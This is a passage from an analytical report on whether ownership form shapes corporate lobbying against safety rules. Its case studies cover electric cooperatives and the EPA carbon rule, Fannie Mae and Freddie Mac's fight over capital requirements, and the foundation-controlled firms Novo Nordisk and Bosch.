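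The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents investor-owned utilities, sued about two weeks later on narrower grounds. It also objected that carbon capture was not ready. But in *EEI Joins Litigation for EPA Clean Air Act 111 Rules* (2024), EEI's president said the group supported EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and EEI asked the court for permission to defend other parts of the rule. NRECA's *Corporate Disclosure Statements* (2024) show that NRECA and four cooperatives filed a second suit jointly with mining and lignite groups.

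EEI's lawsuit was unusual. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer whose comments Bracewell (2024) republished, said the group works by consensus and seldom sues over pollution rules because some members see an advantage in standards they can meet more easily than their competitors. That is the strategy of raising rivals' costs, so EEI's usual restraint is weak evidence of public spirit. Its members also disagreed in 2024, when some joined NRECA and 25 states in the broader attack on EPA's powers, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

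The gap between the associations widened after the Trump administration proposed repeal in June 2025. EPA preferred to stop regulating power plants' carbon emissions altogether, but offered keeping a modest rule as a fallback. NRECA welcomed the proposals in *Electric Co-ops Applaud Trump Administration Proposals to Repeal EPA’s Unlawful Power Sector*. According to *Industry shows tension over EPA plan to kill climate rule* (Chemnick, 2025), EEI effectively endorsed the fallback, asking for a rule that would survive in court and give companies certainty about where to invest.

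EEI had other commercial reasons to want EPA to keep its authority. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that this authority blocked certain federal lawsuits against power companies over climate damage. If EPA gave up that authority, some of those suits might become possible again. Supporting a modest federal rule could therefore be the cheaper choice for an investor-owned utility, so it wouldn't count as a costly position.

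By August 2026 the cooperatives were talking less about coal and more about the gas plants they had begun to build. NRECA reported that its chief executive, Jim Matheson, demanded "a full and complete repeal" during a press call. Oglethorpe Power, a Georgia cooperative, said the rule would leave its new gas capacity idle 60% of the time and cost its members $150–300 million a year in replacement power.

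On 14 September 2026, EPA repealed most of the rule, including the carbon-capture requirements for coal and gas plants (EPA 2026). The repeal was close to the fallback EEI had supported. EPA also proposed to repeal the remaining standards, such as the efficiency limits on new gas turbines. It estimated that the final repeal would save up to $310 billion, and that removing the rest would save only $370 million over 20 years. Oglethorpe's estimate of its own costs alone would exceed $370 million within three years. Either most of Oglethorpe's cost came from the carbon-capture requirement or one of the estimates is badly wrong.

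EEI supported the repeal of the carbon-capture standards, according to Lutz and Lawrence (2026) in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*. Environmental and public-health groups sued over the repeal within days, and Sorg (2026) reported the states' suit in October in *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*. The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, according to Jones (2026) in *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*. The proposal to drop the remaining standards was still pending on 17 November, when Hassanein (2026) described states as divided over it in *States split over EPA proposal to drop GHG rules for power plants*.

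### How much investor-owned utilities differ

EEI's position combines the views of companies that disagree a great deal. *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022), by the climate think tank InfluenceMap, rated the 25 largest investor-owned utilities on their support for policies in line with the Paris climate agreement. It rated four as broadly supportive, ten as mixed and 11 as obstructive. The supportive companies included Exelon and Pacific Gas and Electric, while Southern Company and FirstEnergy were among the lowest scorers. InfluenceMap favours strong climate policy, so its label "obstructive" reflects a judgement about which policies are good. Even so, legal form can't explain the differences between these companies, because all 25 are investor-owned.

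Two European groups in InfluenceMap's analysis, National Grid and Iberdrola, scored better than their American subsidiaries, so companies with the same owner did not always take the same position. InfluenceMap did not score cooperatives, so its ratings can't show whether they would fall at the obstructive end of the scale.

Joshua Basseches, a political scientist who also worked on the CHORUS database of state lobbying positions, offers an explanation for some of the spread. Many states split up their electricity monopolies in the 1990s and early 2000s, leaving some utilities with their power plants and others mainly with the wires. Basseches compared climate laws in California, Massachusetts and Oregon, where Democrats controlled the legislatures.

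California's utilities, which had largely separated from power generation, backed the state's 2006 climate law. They also made sure that other businesses and households would bear the costs, Route Fifty reported in an article on the study. In Massachusetts, utilities without power plants hardly took part in the 2008 debate on the main climate bill because they were busy with a separate renewable-energy bill that could affect their profits. Oregon's utilities, which still owned coal and gas plants, accepted a weak climate policy but resisted anything that might lead to a price on carbon.

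Three states are a small sample, and they differ in more than who owns the power plants, but the simple model in the first section does predict this pattern. California's utilities had little to lose from the law and stood to gain good publicity and payments for energy efficiency, so a company that cared only about profit could have supported it.

### Coal debts, low bills and member voting

Cooperatives' coal plants give them a similar reason to resist carbon rules. In a 2024 motion, NRECA warned that early closures would strand hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. If a cooperative with 150,000 members still owes $300 million on a plant when it closes, the debt comes to $2,000 per member, on top of the cost of replacement power. An investor-owned utility might persuade regulators to let it charge customers for the loss, or its shareholders might have to absorb some of it, but a cooperative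 has no shareholders.

One plant's sale suggests that what a company owns matters more than its legal form. In 2022, Great River Energy, a Minnesota cooperative, sold North Dakota's largest coal plant to Rainbow Energy, a for-profit company. Two years later, Rainbow joined the mining groups and the cooperatives, which own similar plants, in their lawsuit. Great River was not a named plaintiff, though it might have stayed out for reasons other than the sale.

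Keeping bills low is another plausible motive. Cooperatives serve 92% of the country's persistently poor counties, according to NRECA, and Associated Electric, one of the cooperatives that sued, says its consumers earn $50,000 a year on average. Cooperatives also objected to the limits on new gas plants, which coal debts can't explain. Rising demand, partly from data centres, has made it more expensive to leave a new plant idle.

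The two explanations usually predict the same position because members repay the debts through their bills. Their predictions differ when a coal plant costs more to run than its replacement. A board that cared only about bills would want to close the plant, since members have to repay its debt either way. Smith argues that cooperatives rely too heavily on coal that is expensive and harmful to rural residents. If so, some boards are protecting plants at their members' expense.

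Smith blames weak elections. Some cooperatives give customers one vote for each electricity meter they have. Smith also accuses boards of encouraging proxy voting, obstructing challengers and making it hard for members to vote. A household has even less influence over a coal plant, because its vote reaches the plant's owner through two boards. Managers who built a plant could therefore keep defending it long after most members would have preferred something cheaper.

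Better elections might not have changed NRECA's position on carbon, though. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, so a cooperative's members would pay for their own plant's reductions but get only a tiny share of the climate benefit. A perfectly democratic cooperative could reasonably oppose the rule for that reason. Members would also get cleaner local air if a coal plant closed, but they might value that less than a lower bill.

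The federal limits on mercury and soot are a better test of cooperatives' concern for their members' health, because these pollutants do much of their harm to people who live near the plant. NRECA opposed the stricter limits that EPA set in 2024. When EPA repealed them in February 2026, NRECA's *EPA Repeals Mercury Rule That Threatened Critical Electric Co-op Generation* said the limits would have forced many coal units to close or add expensive controls, with no meaningful health benefit. Cooperatives may sincerely believe this, but the repeal also saves them a lot of money. Nobody appears to have tested whether cooperatives with competitive elections take a different view.

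On this evidence, the power plants a utility owns predict its lobbying better than its legal form does. Investor-owned utilities range from supporters of climate policy to determined opponents, and whether they own power plants explains at least some of the difference. The evidence doesn't compare cooperatives and investor-owned utilities with equal shares of coal, so NRECA's harder line could be due to its members' plants or to cooperatives' lack of outside shareholders, who could share losses and earn a return on new equipment. If the second explanation is right, member ownership does affect lobbying, by making utilities less willing to accept a costly safety rule.

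## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on their own capital rules

Unlike nonprofit nursing homes and electric cooperatives, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had outside shareholders who expected profits to grow. Congress had also given them a public mission to support the market for home loans. They fought hardest against rules on their own financial soundness, including how much capital they had to hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs a company's losses before its lenders lose anything. If either company ran out of capital, taxpayers would probably have to cover further losses.

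### The charter and the implicit guarantee

Fannie Mae began during the Great Depression as a government agency that bought mortgages from lenders, which gave them cash to lend again. In 1968 the government turned it into a company with traded shares, mainly to get its debt off the federal books. Congress chartered Freddie Mac two years later. Both companies kept some of the mortgages they bought and earned the difference between the interest homeowners paid and the companies' own borrowing costs. They bundled others into securities and charged a fee to guarantee the payments.

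The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and Derivatives* lists the privileges that came with the charters, including exemption from state and local taxes and a line of credit at the Treasury. According to the Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse*, Congress wanted to keep Fannie Mae's borrowing costs close to what they had been under government ownership, so that mortgage rates would not rise. No law required the government to rescue either company, but investors assumed it would. This implicit guarantee let both companies borrow almost as cheaply as the Treasury. It also removed a normal restraint, because lenders usually charge a company more as its capital gets thinner.

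A 1992 law required the companies to hold capital worth 2.5% of the mortgages they kept and 0.45% of those they only guaranteed. Banks had to hold at least 4% against mortgages. The law also created a dedicated regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), with weaker powers over capital and enforcement than bank regulators had. Armando Falcon, who later ran OFHEO, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency was "almost designed to fail".

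### Why thin capital raised returns

Suppose that a company holds $100 billion of mortgages that earn 5.6% after running costs, and that it borrows at 5%. Its return on equity, the yearly profit divided by shareholders' money, is

return on equity = 5% + (5.6% − 5%) / capital ratio

The table uses these invented numbers and ignores tax. The middle row adds 30% to the minimum. OFHEO's former director testified that the agency did the same at both companies after their accounting scandals (Lockhart 2010).

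| Capital ratio | Shareholders' money | Yearly profit | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $2.5 billion | $0.725 billion | 29% |
| 3.25% | $3.25 billion | $0.763 billion | 23.5% |
| 5% | $5 billion | $0.85 billion | 17% |

Doubling the requirement from 2.5% to 5% raises profit slightly, because the company pays interest on less debt, but it spreads that profit over twice as much shareholders' money. It also doubles the loss the company can survive. A 3% fall in the value of the mortgages would make the company in the first row insolvent, but not the one in the last row.

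A company could instead meet the higher ratio by shrinking. With the original $2.5 billion, it could hold only $50 billion of mortgages. Fannie Mae's leaders had strong reasons to avoid shrinking. In 1999 the chief executive, Franklin Raines, promised to double earnings per share in five years, which requires growth of about 15% a year. More than $52 million of the $90 million he earned from 1998 to 2003 depended on earnings-per-share targets. In the first section's model, a stricter capital rule had a large negative P for both the company and the people who decided its lobbying position.

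### Fannie Mae's campaign against its regulator

The best account of how Fannie Mae dealt with its regulator, OFHEO, is OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006). OFHEO was not a neutral source, because it was describing attacks on itself. But it had reviewed nearly 8 million pages of documents, and its account of the lobbying relies on Fannie Mae's emails and on sworn testimony from the company's chief lobbyist.

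Unlike the main bank regulators, which fund themselves with fees from banks, OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year. Fannie Mae worked to keep it that way. A January 2000 memo to Raines included "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" in a list of requests. According to OFHEO, the company's lobbyists also tried to keep the agency poorly funded, so that it would have to rely on Fannie Mae for information and expertise.

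Fannie Mae also looked for ways to set other agencies against OFHEO. In 2001 it opposed a risk-based capital rule that OFHEO was proposing. One of the company's outside lawyers asked its general counsel whether the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) might "come to our aid". The lawyer suggested that HUD could send the dispute to the Justice Department if it became convinced that the rule had a legal flaw.

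The lobbying became more aggressive after OFHEO opened a special examination of Fannie Mae's accounting in 2003. In April 2004 Senator Christopher Bond, who chaired the subcommittee that handled HUD's budget, asked HUD's inspector general to investigate how OFHEO was conducting the examination. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of the request on Fannie Mae's computers. Duane Duncan, the company's head of government relations, testified that Fannie Mae had instigated the request and that its top executives expected the inspector general's findings to discredit the examination.

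Bond gave a different reason. Just before a Senate committee was due to consider a bill on the two companies, OFHEO had announced that Fannie Mae might have to restate its earnings. Bond said this was apparently "a cynical attempt to unfairly influence the political process", according to National Mortgage News' *Senator Seeks Probe of OFHEO*. His complaint had some substance, because the inspector general's report raised serious questions about OFHEO's conduct, according to National Mortgage News' *GSE Bill Seeks Probe of Fannie Lobbying*, and several lawmakers wanted its leaders replaced. A company under examination is entitled to object to leaks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed with OFHEO on the accounting in December 2004 and told Fannie Mae to restate its results.

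Fannie Mae's lobbyists also worked on a plan to withhold $10 million of OFHEO's funding until the agency had a new director. Congress dropped the plan and instead passed a non-binding call for the director and deputy director to leave. In a November 2004 memo to Raines, Daniel Mudd, then chief operating officer, wrote of the company's earlier political record that "we always won, we took no prisoners".

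OFHEO estimated in 2006 that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion, and the company agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. OFHEO said that executives had manipulated the accounts to increase their bonuses. Raines denied wrongdoing, and in 2012 a federal judge dismissed shareholders' fraud claims against him in a ruling that did not concern the lobbying.

### Lobbying money and the bills that failed

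CBS News' *Fannie, Freddie Spent $200M To Buy Influence* put the two companies' lobbying spending at $170 million over the decade to 2008. Their spending peaked at more than $26 million in 2004, the year of the campaign against OFHEO. Inman's *Fannie Mae lobbying spend grows* (2006) ranked Freddie Mac 11th among corporations and Fannie Mae 15th, based on incomplete filings for 2005.

Campaign contributions were smaller but reached most of Congress. The Center for Responsive Politics' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Invest in Lawmakers* (2008) counted $4.8 million in contributions to 354 sitting members since 1989, with 57% going to Democrats. The money came from the companies' political action committees and employees. Freddie Mac also paid a record $3.8 million to settle charges that it had illegally used company resources for campaign fundraising, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Freddie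 Mac's $3.8 Million Settlement With FEC*.

Several bills to strengthen oversight failed in these years. One proposal in 2003 would have moved oversight to the Treasury. A Senate committee took up another bill in April 2004, and in 2005 the House passed one that the Senate never voted on. The best-documented lobbying campaign was against a 2005 bill from Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican, which would have tightened regulation and made both companies smaller. The Senate Banking Committee approved it in July, with all Republicans voting for it and all Democrats against.

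Freddie Mac then secretly paid a consulting firm, DCI, $2 million to stop the bill. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Mortgage firm arranged for stealth campaign*, an Associated Press story, describes how DCI targeted 17 Republican senators over about a year. Prominent constituents and donors urged the senators to defeat the bill. Hagel and 25 other Republicans wrote to the Senate majority leader asking for a vote, but the bill never got one.

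The secret campaign is good evidence of what Freddie Mac wanted, but it's hard to tell whether it changed the outcome. Eight of the 17 targeted senators signed Hagel's letter, as did 18 of the other 38 Republicans, about 47% of each group. DCI may have picked senators who were especially likely to support the bill, in which case the campaign could have had an effect despite the equal rates. And Democratic opposition was already a serious obstacle to the bill.

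### The housing mission as an argument

The companies argued that stricter rules, including higher capital requirements, would make mortgages more expensive. In the example above, a company that wanted to keep its 29% return after its capital ratio doubled would need another $600 million a year. If homeowners paid all of it, their rates would rise by 0.6 percentage points, or about $1,200 a year on a $200,000 loan.

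But that is close to a worst case. If shareholders had accepted a 17% return, rates would not have had to rise at all, and shareholders had some reason to accept a lower return because a company with more capital is a safer investment. The share of the cost passed on to homeowners depended largely on how much profit shareholders would give up. Competition from other lenders would also have limited any increase.

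The mission helped the companies present their own interests as the public's. OFHEO summarised Fannie Mae's message as "what is good for Fannie Mae is good for housing and the nation". The people who contacted senators about Hagel's bill warned that it might harm the housing boom, without mentioning that Freddie Mac was paying for the campaign.

The mission also brought the companies allies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac belonged to the Homeownership Alliance alongside estate agents, builders, nonprofits and consumer advocates. The alliance's stated aim was affordable housing, but it also opposed tighter controls on the two companies, its largest members. In 2003 its president defended their risk-based capital test as "the toughest in the financial services industry". Fannie Mae also opened more than 50 local partnership offices, and its foundation gave money to charities and housing groups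 in lawmakers' home districts. Some of this work did good, and that made it more politically useful to the company.

There are two reasons to doubt that concern for homebuyers explains the lobbying. A study cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission estimated that more than half of the companies' federal subsidy went to shareholders instead of homebuyers. The companies had also resisted efforts to toughen their mission. HUD issued a weak rule when it first tried to set affordable-housing goals for Fannie Mae, because of criticism from the companies and the rest of the industry. In the 1990s their lobbyists helped win permission to count securities issued by other firms towards the goals. A company that put the mission first might have opposed higher capital requirements, but it would have had less reason to fight obligations to serve poorer borrowers.

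### Conventional firms in the same years

On their own capital rules, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac behaved much like financial firms without a public mission, which also wanted to hold less capital. In 2004 the SEC let the largest Wall Street investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, a change the banks had sought. Large commercial banks lobbied regulators over Basel II, an international agreement that would let them use internal models too.

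Some conventional firms wanted tighter regulation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. General Electric's mortgage-insurance business helped fund FM Policy Focus, a group that lobbied to contain the two companies, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Spent $5.9MM on Lobbying in 1st Half '03*. General Electric competed with them for some of the same business, so stricter rules for them could have helped it. Its lobbying position therefore doesn't by itself show that it cared more about financial safety than the two companies, which had a public mission.

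The two companies stood out for their political spending. In 2006 Fannie Mae gave almost $1 million in contributions and Freddie Mac more than $600,000, while Countrywide, the country's biggest mortgage lender, gave $250,000, according to KALW (2008). This was probably because much of the two companies' profit depended on privileges that Congress could take away, rather than because of their mission. Almost any firm in that position would spend heavily on politics.

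The charter therefore probably did not make either company more willing to accept a costly capital rule. It may have made them better at fighting one, because they could claim more easily than an investment bank that their profits helped families buy homes.

### The 2008 takeover and the new regulator

Both companies lost billions of dollars as house prices fell, but OFHEO loosened its limits on their portfolios and the extra capital requirement even as the losses grew. In July 2008 Congress finally passed a law to replace OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had stronger powers over capital and did not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. In September the new agency took control of both companies by putting them into conservatorship. They eventually drew about $190 billion from the Treasury, though they have since paid it more than that in dividends.

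The takeover gave the government control of both companies, which also ended their lobbying. The government barred them from political activity, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GOP Lawmakers Suggest Fannie and Freddie Are Lobbying Again* (2014). Before the takeover, they had lobbied against their regulator despite their public mission.

The argument over capital has returned with plans to sell shares in the companies again. *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (Martinez, 2026) reported that analysts in June 2026 expected further delays to privatisation. *GSE capital rule revamp plan coming soon, investor predicts* (Sinnock, 2026) reported that an investor predicted in July that the regulator would soon revise its capital rule, which could make a share offering more valuable. If the revision lowers the requirement, the return on each dollar of shareholders'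 money would rise for the same reason as in the table.

### How far the case applies to benefit corporations

Like a benefit corporation with outside investors, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both a public purpose and shareholders who expected a return. Shareholders elected most of Fannie Mae's directors, though the U.S. president could appoint a minority. Mudd, who had run Fannie Mae, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the companies' troubles came from having to balance financial goals against the mission, but he had an obvious reason to blame Fannie Mae's structure instead of its management.

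The mission of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was in one respect stronger than a benefit corporation's, because Congress had written it into law and shareholders could not vote to remove it. The companies also had to meet housing goals set by the government. Their lobbying is therefore more discouraging for anyone who hopes a written purpose will restrain a company.

The implicit guarantee made it unusually profitable for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to hold little capital. Most benefit corporations have nothing like it, so the case probably exaggerates how hard they would fight a similar rule. They also rarely have a regulator of their own whose budget and leadership they could attack, so a benefit corporation that disliked a safety rule would more often have to lobby against the rule itself, alongside the rest of its industry.

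The purpose named in a company's charter also affects how it can argue against a rule. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could argue that a rule that protected taxpayers threatened their housing mission. A benefit corporation can do the same when a safety rule protects a public good other than the one in its charter. The student lender MPower, for example, could argue this way against a consumer-protection rule, though it would be harder if its charter also named borrowers' financial safety.

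## Companies controlled by charitable foundations: Novo Nordisk and Bosch

Pressure to increase earnings quickly gave Fannie Mae a reason to fight stricter capital rules. A company controlled by a charitable foundation faces less of this pressure, because the foundation usually intends to keep it for generations. If companies fight safety rules because their shareholders are impatient, foundation-controlled companies should fight those rules less.

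### How a foundation controls a company

*Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) reviews research on foundations that own and control companies. In the much more common kind of corporate foundation, a company sets up a charity and directs its giving. Foundations that control companies are most common in northern Europe, especially Denmark, where their companies make up about half of the stock market's value.

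Such a foundation usually begins when an entrepreneur gives it the company's shares. The gift is irrevocable, and the foundation has no owners or members. Its board typically chooses its own successors and must follow the founder's charter. The charter may require the foundation to keep a majority of the company's votes, look after employees or give surplus money to research (Thomsen, 2012, *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations?*). In Denmark, a foundation's sole purpose can be to run a business.

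Many foundations keep control by splitting the shares into two classes. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, A shares make up about 24% of the share capital, and each has ten times the votes of a B share. The A shares' portion of the votes is therefore

(24 × 10) / (24 × 10 + 76 × 1) = 240 / 316 = 76%

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares through a holding company, along with some B shares, so it has about 77% of the votes with 28% of the capital. Other investors can trade the remaining B shares, but they can't outvote the foundation when shareholders elect directors.

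This structure protects a company's mission far more strongly than a benefit corporation's charter does, because the foundation may not sell its A shares. But the foundation's purposes are to give its companies a stable basis for business and research and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Neither purpose requires Novo Nordisk to support rules that protect the public, and the first could justify opposing them.

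Denmark's Foundation Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundations. It must approve changes to a charter and can replace a board that breaks the law or ignores the charter. According to Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), it can't intervene in ordinary business decisions. A decision to lobby against a safety rule would normally be one of these, so the agency would have no reason to get involved.

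Bosch, the German engineering group and one of the world's largest car-parts suppliers, separates ownership from voting control. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes. A separate trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no claim on the profits. Thomsen thinks tax practice explains the split, because the state where Bosch is based grants charities tax exemption only if they stay out of managing their companies. Without votes, the charity can't tell Bosch's lobbyists what to do.

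### What researchers have found about these companies

Most of the evidence comes from Denmark. In the studies that Thomsen reviews, foundation-owned companies replaced their executives and directors less often, did more research, borrowed less and had steadier earnings than other companies. They also grew more slowly, at 4.8% a year between 2000 and 2012 compared with 6.7% for other Danish firms. One likely reason is that foundations avoid takeovers that would dilute their control or require heavy borrowing.

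The results on profit are mixed. An early study of the 300 largest Danish non-financial companies found no significant difference in returns. A later study of all Danish foundation-owned companies found lower average returns on assets, although the large companies did better than their peers and the small ones did worse. German foundation-owned companies earned a significantly lower return on equity, partly because they borrowed less and perhaps because they kept more staff. Thomsen also reports that foundation-owned companies pay their employees well and dismiss them less often.

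Foundation ownership may not cause these differences. Founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, and few companies change to or from this form. One study followed companies that changed to foundation ownership and found no significant effect on their performance compared with similar firms. Several company-owning foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, have also helped fund Thomsen's research project, which is a possible conflict of interest.

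None of the Danish, Swedish or German studies in Thomsen's review measures lobbying. Treating employees well is some evidence that a company will give up profit for other people, but nonprofit nursing homes employed more staff than for-profit ones, and the nonprofits' association still fought the staffing rule.

### Novo Nordisk's suspension in Britain

In March 2023 the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended Novo Nordisk for two years for serious breaches of its code of practice. The company had paid for a course that taught health professionals how to set up weight-loss services. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*, the course was clearly linked to promoting Saxenda, the company's weight-loss drug. The body that enforces the code concluded that this was a large-scale promotional campaign "which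 Novo Nordisk knowingly paid for and which was disguised", as pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI after code breach* reports.

Doctors need to know who is paying for advice about a drug, so the code protects patients as well as the industry's reputation. The ABPI said its board had imposed such a serious sanction only seven times in the previous 40 years. It also ordered two further audits and quarterly progress reports. Novo Nordisk regained full membership after the two years, according to Pharmacy Business.

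The misconduct counts against the idea that a foundation's control makes a company reliably careful about rules that protect patients. It isn't direct evidence about lobbying, because it involved marketing. Conventional corporations have also broken the code, and the ABPI suspended the Japanese drug company Astellas in 2016.

The suspension also reduced Novo Nordisk's political influence for a while, because the company lost its places on the ABPI's board and working groups. A senior Novo Nordisk manager had been the association's president, according to Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*.

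### Novo Nordisk's campaign against copies of semaglutide

Semaglutide is the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's best-selling drugs, Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. US law allows pharmacies to compound medicines (prepare them to order) and gives them more freedom to copy an approved drug during a shortage. When demand for semaglutide exceeded supply in 2022, compounded versions, often sold at much lower prices, became a large business.

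On 22 October 2024, Novo Nordisk asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add semaglutide to its lists of drugs that are demonstrably difficult to compound. If the FDA agreed, pharmacists, doctors and the larger suppliers known as outsourcing facilities could no longer compound it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). In a separate petition, the company asked the FDA to keep semaglutide off the list of ingredients that outsourcing facilities may use when there is no shortage.

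Novo Nordisk argued that semaglutide is a complex molecule and that copies can contain different impurities and break down differently. Its October filing cited 388 serious adverse events linked to compounded semaglutide since 2018, ten of them involving deaths, according to Venable's *Novo Nordisk Pushes for FDA Listing of Semaglutide Products* (2024). An adverse event report records a problem in someone who took a drug, but doesn't prove that the drug caused it. The reports also can't show whether copies are riskier than Ozempic or Wegovy. Novo Nordisk (2025) noted in a later filing to the FDA that manufacturers must report every problem they know about, while ordinary pharmacies need not report any. The true number of problems with copies may therefore be higher than 388, but nobody can calculate a reliable rate from these data.

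That later filing contained more direct evidence. One outsourcing facility had recalled more than 13,000 vials because it could not be sure they were sterile. Injecting a drug that isn't sterile is a serious risk, and Congress created the rules for outsourcing facilities after contaminated injections from a compounding pharmacy caused a deadly meningitis outbreak in 2012. Novo Nordisk also reported that a sample from another supplier contained 0.11% of an unknown impurity and 0.08% of a faulty version of the molecule. It warned that such impurities could provoke an immune reaction, but its prediction for the faulty molecule came from computer modelling, not from reactions in patients.

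Compounding pharmacies disputed the safety case. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding (2024) said their ingredients had to come from FDA-registered manufacturers, and its chief executive told Pharmaceutical Technology that testing laboratories had found impurity levels within accepted ranges. The alliance also asked why Novo Nordisk had waited two and a half years to act if it was so worried about patients. The delay is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because growing sales of copies threatened more patients as well as more of the company's revenue.

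Outsourcing facilities accused Novo Nordisk of trying to protect its profits. The company replied that the law requires the FDA to consider whether patients have a clinical need for compounded versions, and that economic effects are irrelevant. This may be a good legal answer, but it doesn't show why the company asked for the ban. The ban would have cost Novo Nordisk almost nothing to obey and would have removed its cheapest competitors, which goes further than raising rivals' costs. In the first section's model, P was positive, so a company that cared only about profit would have made the same request.

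On 28 August 2024, nearly two months before Novo Nordisk's request, its conventionally owned competitor Eli Lilly asked the FDA to put its own drug, tirzepatide, on the same lists. Eli Lilly's largest shareholder is a charitable endowment, but it owns only about a tenth of the company and does not control it. The two companies' different ownership had no visible effect on their positions.

Novo Nordisk has also made the same argument about an older drug. BioSpace's *Novo Launches Citizen Petition to Block Compounded Victoza* reports a similar request about liraglutide, the ingredient in Victoza and Saxenda. The company cited 44 adverse events, 38 of them serious, and one death. It may be right about the danger in both cases, but its support for these bans is very weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety rule that reduced its own sales.

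### Bosch and vehicle emissions

Emission rules are a harder test for Bosch because some of them threaten its own products. A tighter limit on exhaust pollution can increase sales of the fuel-injection systems and sensors that Bosch makes, but a ban on selling new combustion-engine cars would destroy part of its business. Bosch has said that making a diesel injection system takes ten workers for every one needed to make the equivalent parts for an electric car, so a ban could also eliminate many jobs at the company.

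Bosch's public statements broadly follow these interests. In April 2018 it announced that its engineers had cut a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, to 13 milligrams per kilometre, about a tenth of the limit due in 2020. Volkmar Denner, then its chief executive, also called on regulators to measure carbon dioxide on the road instead of in the laboratory, and to count the emissions from producing fuel and electricity. Road tests would make it harder for carmakers to understate their emissions. Counting emissions from electricity is scientifically reasonable, but it makes electric cars look less clean, which would help a company that sells diesel parts.

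When the European Union was considering a ban on new combustion-engine cars in 2021, Denner argued that climate policy should get rid of fossil fuels, not the engine. He may have been sincere, since an engine running on fuel made with renewable electricity adds little carbon dioxide to the air. But such fuel was scarce and expensive, and the argument favoured a product that Bosch already made. Bosch was also investing heavily in electric-car parts, so it was not simply trying to stop the shift to electric cars.

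Bosch can be compared with Continental, another large German supplier, which is publicly listed and a little under half owned by its largest shareholder, the Schaeffler family. Bosch and Continental both supplied engine-control equipment that carmakers used in diesel cars with illegally high emissions. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 and Continental €100 million in 2024, both for negligent supervision. Charitable ownership did not keep Bosch out of the diesel scandal, but two fines are too little evidence to rank the companies' conduct.

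Bosch's and Continental's lobbying is less clearly documented. The European Commission publishes responses to its consultations on vehicle rules, so a researcher could compare what each company asked for on the same proposal. The best comparison would use responses from before September 2021, when Continental spun off its engine business as Vitesco. After that, Continental had less to lose than Bosch from a ban on combustion engines, so a difference in their positions might reflect their products rather than their owners.

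### Whether a linked charity restrains or helps a company

A foundation might restrain a company by choosing public-spirited directors. But a charity can also help a company lobby, because officials may trust a charity's opinion more than a company's, although tax law limits how much US charities can lobby. The best evidence on this comes from US corporate foundations, which companies control, so it applies only indirectly to Novo Nordisk and Bosch.

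*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. It pairs 892 large companies with 11,002 nonprofits. All of them had commented on rules, and each nonprofit had received a grant from a corporate foundation. For each pair and year, the study checks whether both commented on the same rule and whether the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

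A given company and nonprofit commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of cases. With controls for each pair's usual behaviour, a recent grant was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76% of the average rate. In the strictest model, which also accounted for yearly changes in each company's and nonprofit's overall activity, the increase was 46%. In that model, grants made the year after a comment did not predict joint commenting, so the grants don't look like a reward for earlier support.

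A nonprofit's comments were more similar in language to its donor's after a recent grant. The difference was 4.7% of a standard deviation, or 6.1% of a standard deviation when the researchers compared each pair only with itself at other times. Both effects are small, and the second was significant only at the 10% level. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to a company's comments when a recent grant recipient had commented on the same rule.

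One of the study's examples concerns a financial safety rule. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for poorer families' access to housing and credit. The next year both objected to a proposal that would have made lenders keep some of the risk on mortgages unless borrowers made large down payments. The researchers do not accuse either organisation of deception. Greenlining had its own obvious reason to worry about down payments, so the grant may have paid for advocacy it already wanted to do. Still, officials who didn't know about the grant could have overestimated how much independent support the bank's position had.

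Companies also seem to direct some of their giving towards politicians who matter to them. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, found that a nonprofit was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation's grant if a politician sat on its board, after controlling for its size, field and state. They then compared how strongly charitable giving and political action committee (PAC) contributions responded when a member of Congress joined committees that handled a company's issues. The responses were 0.040 and 0.637, which gives

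politically motivated share of giving = 0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3%

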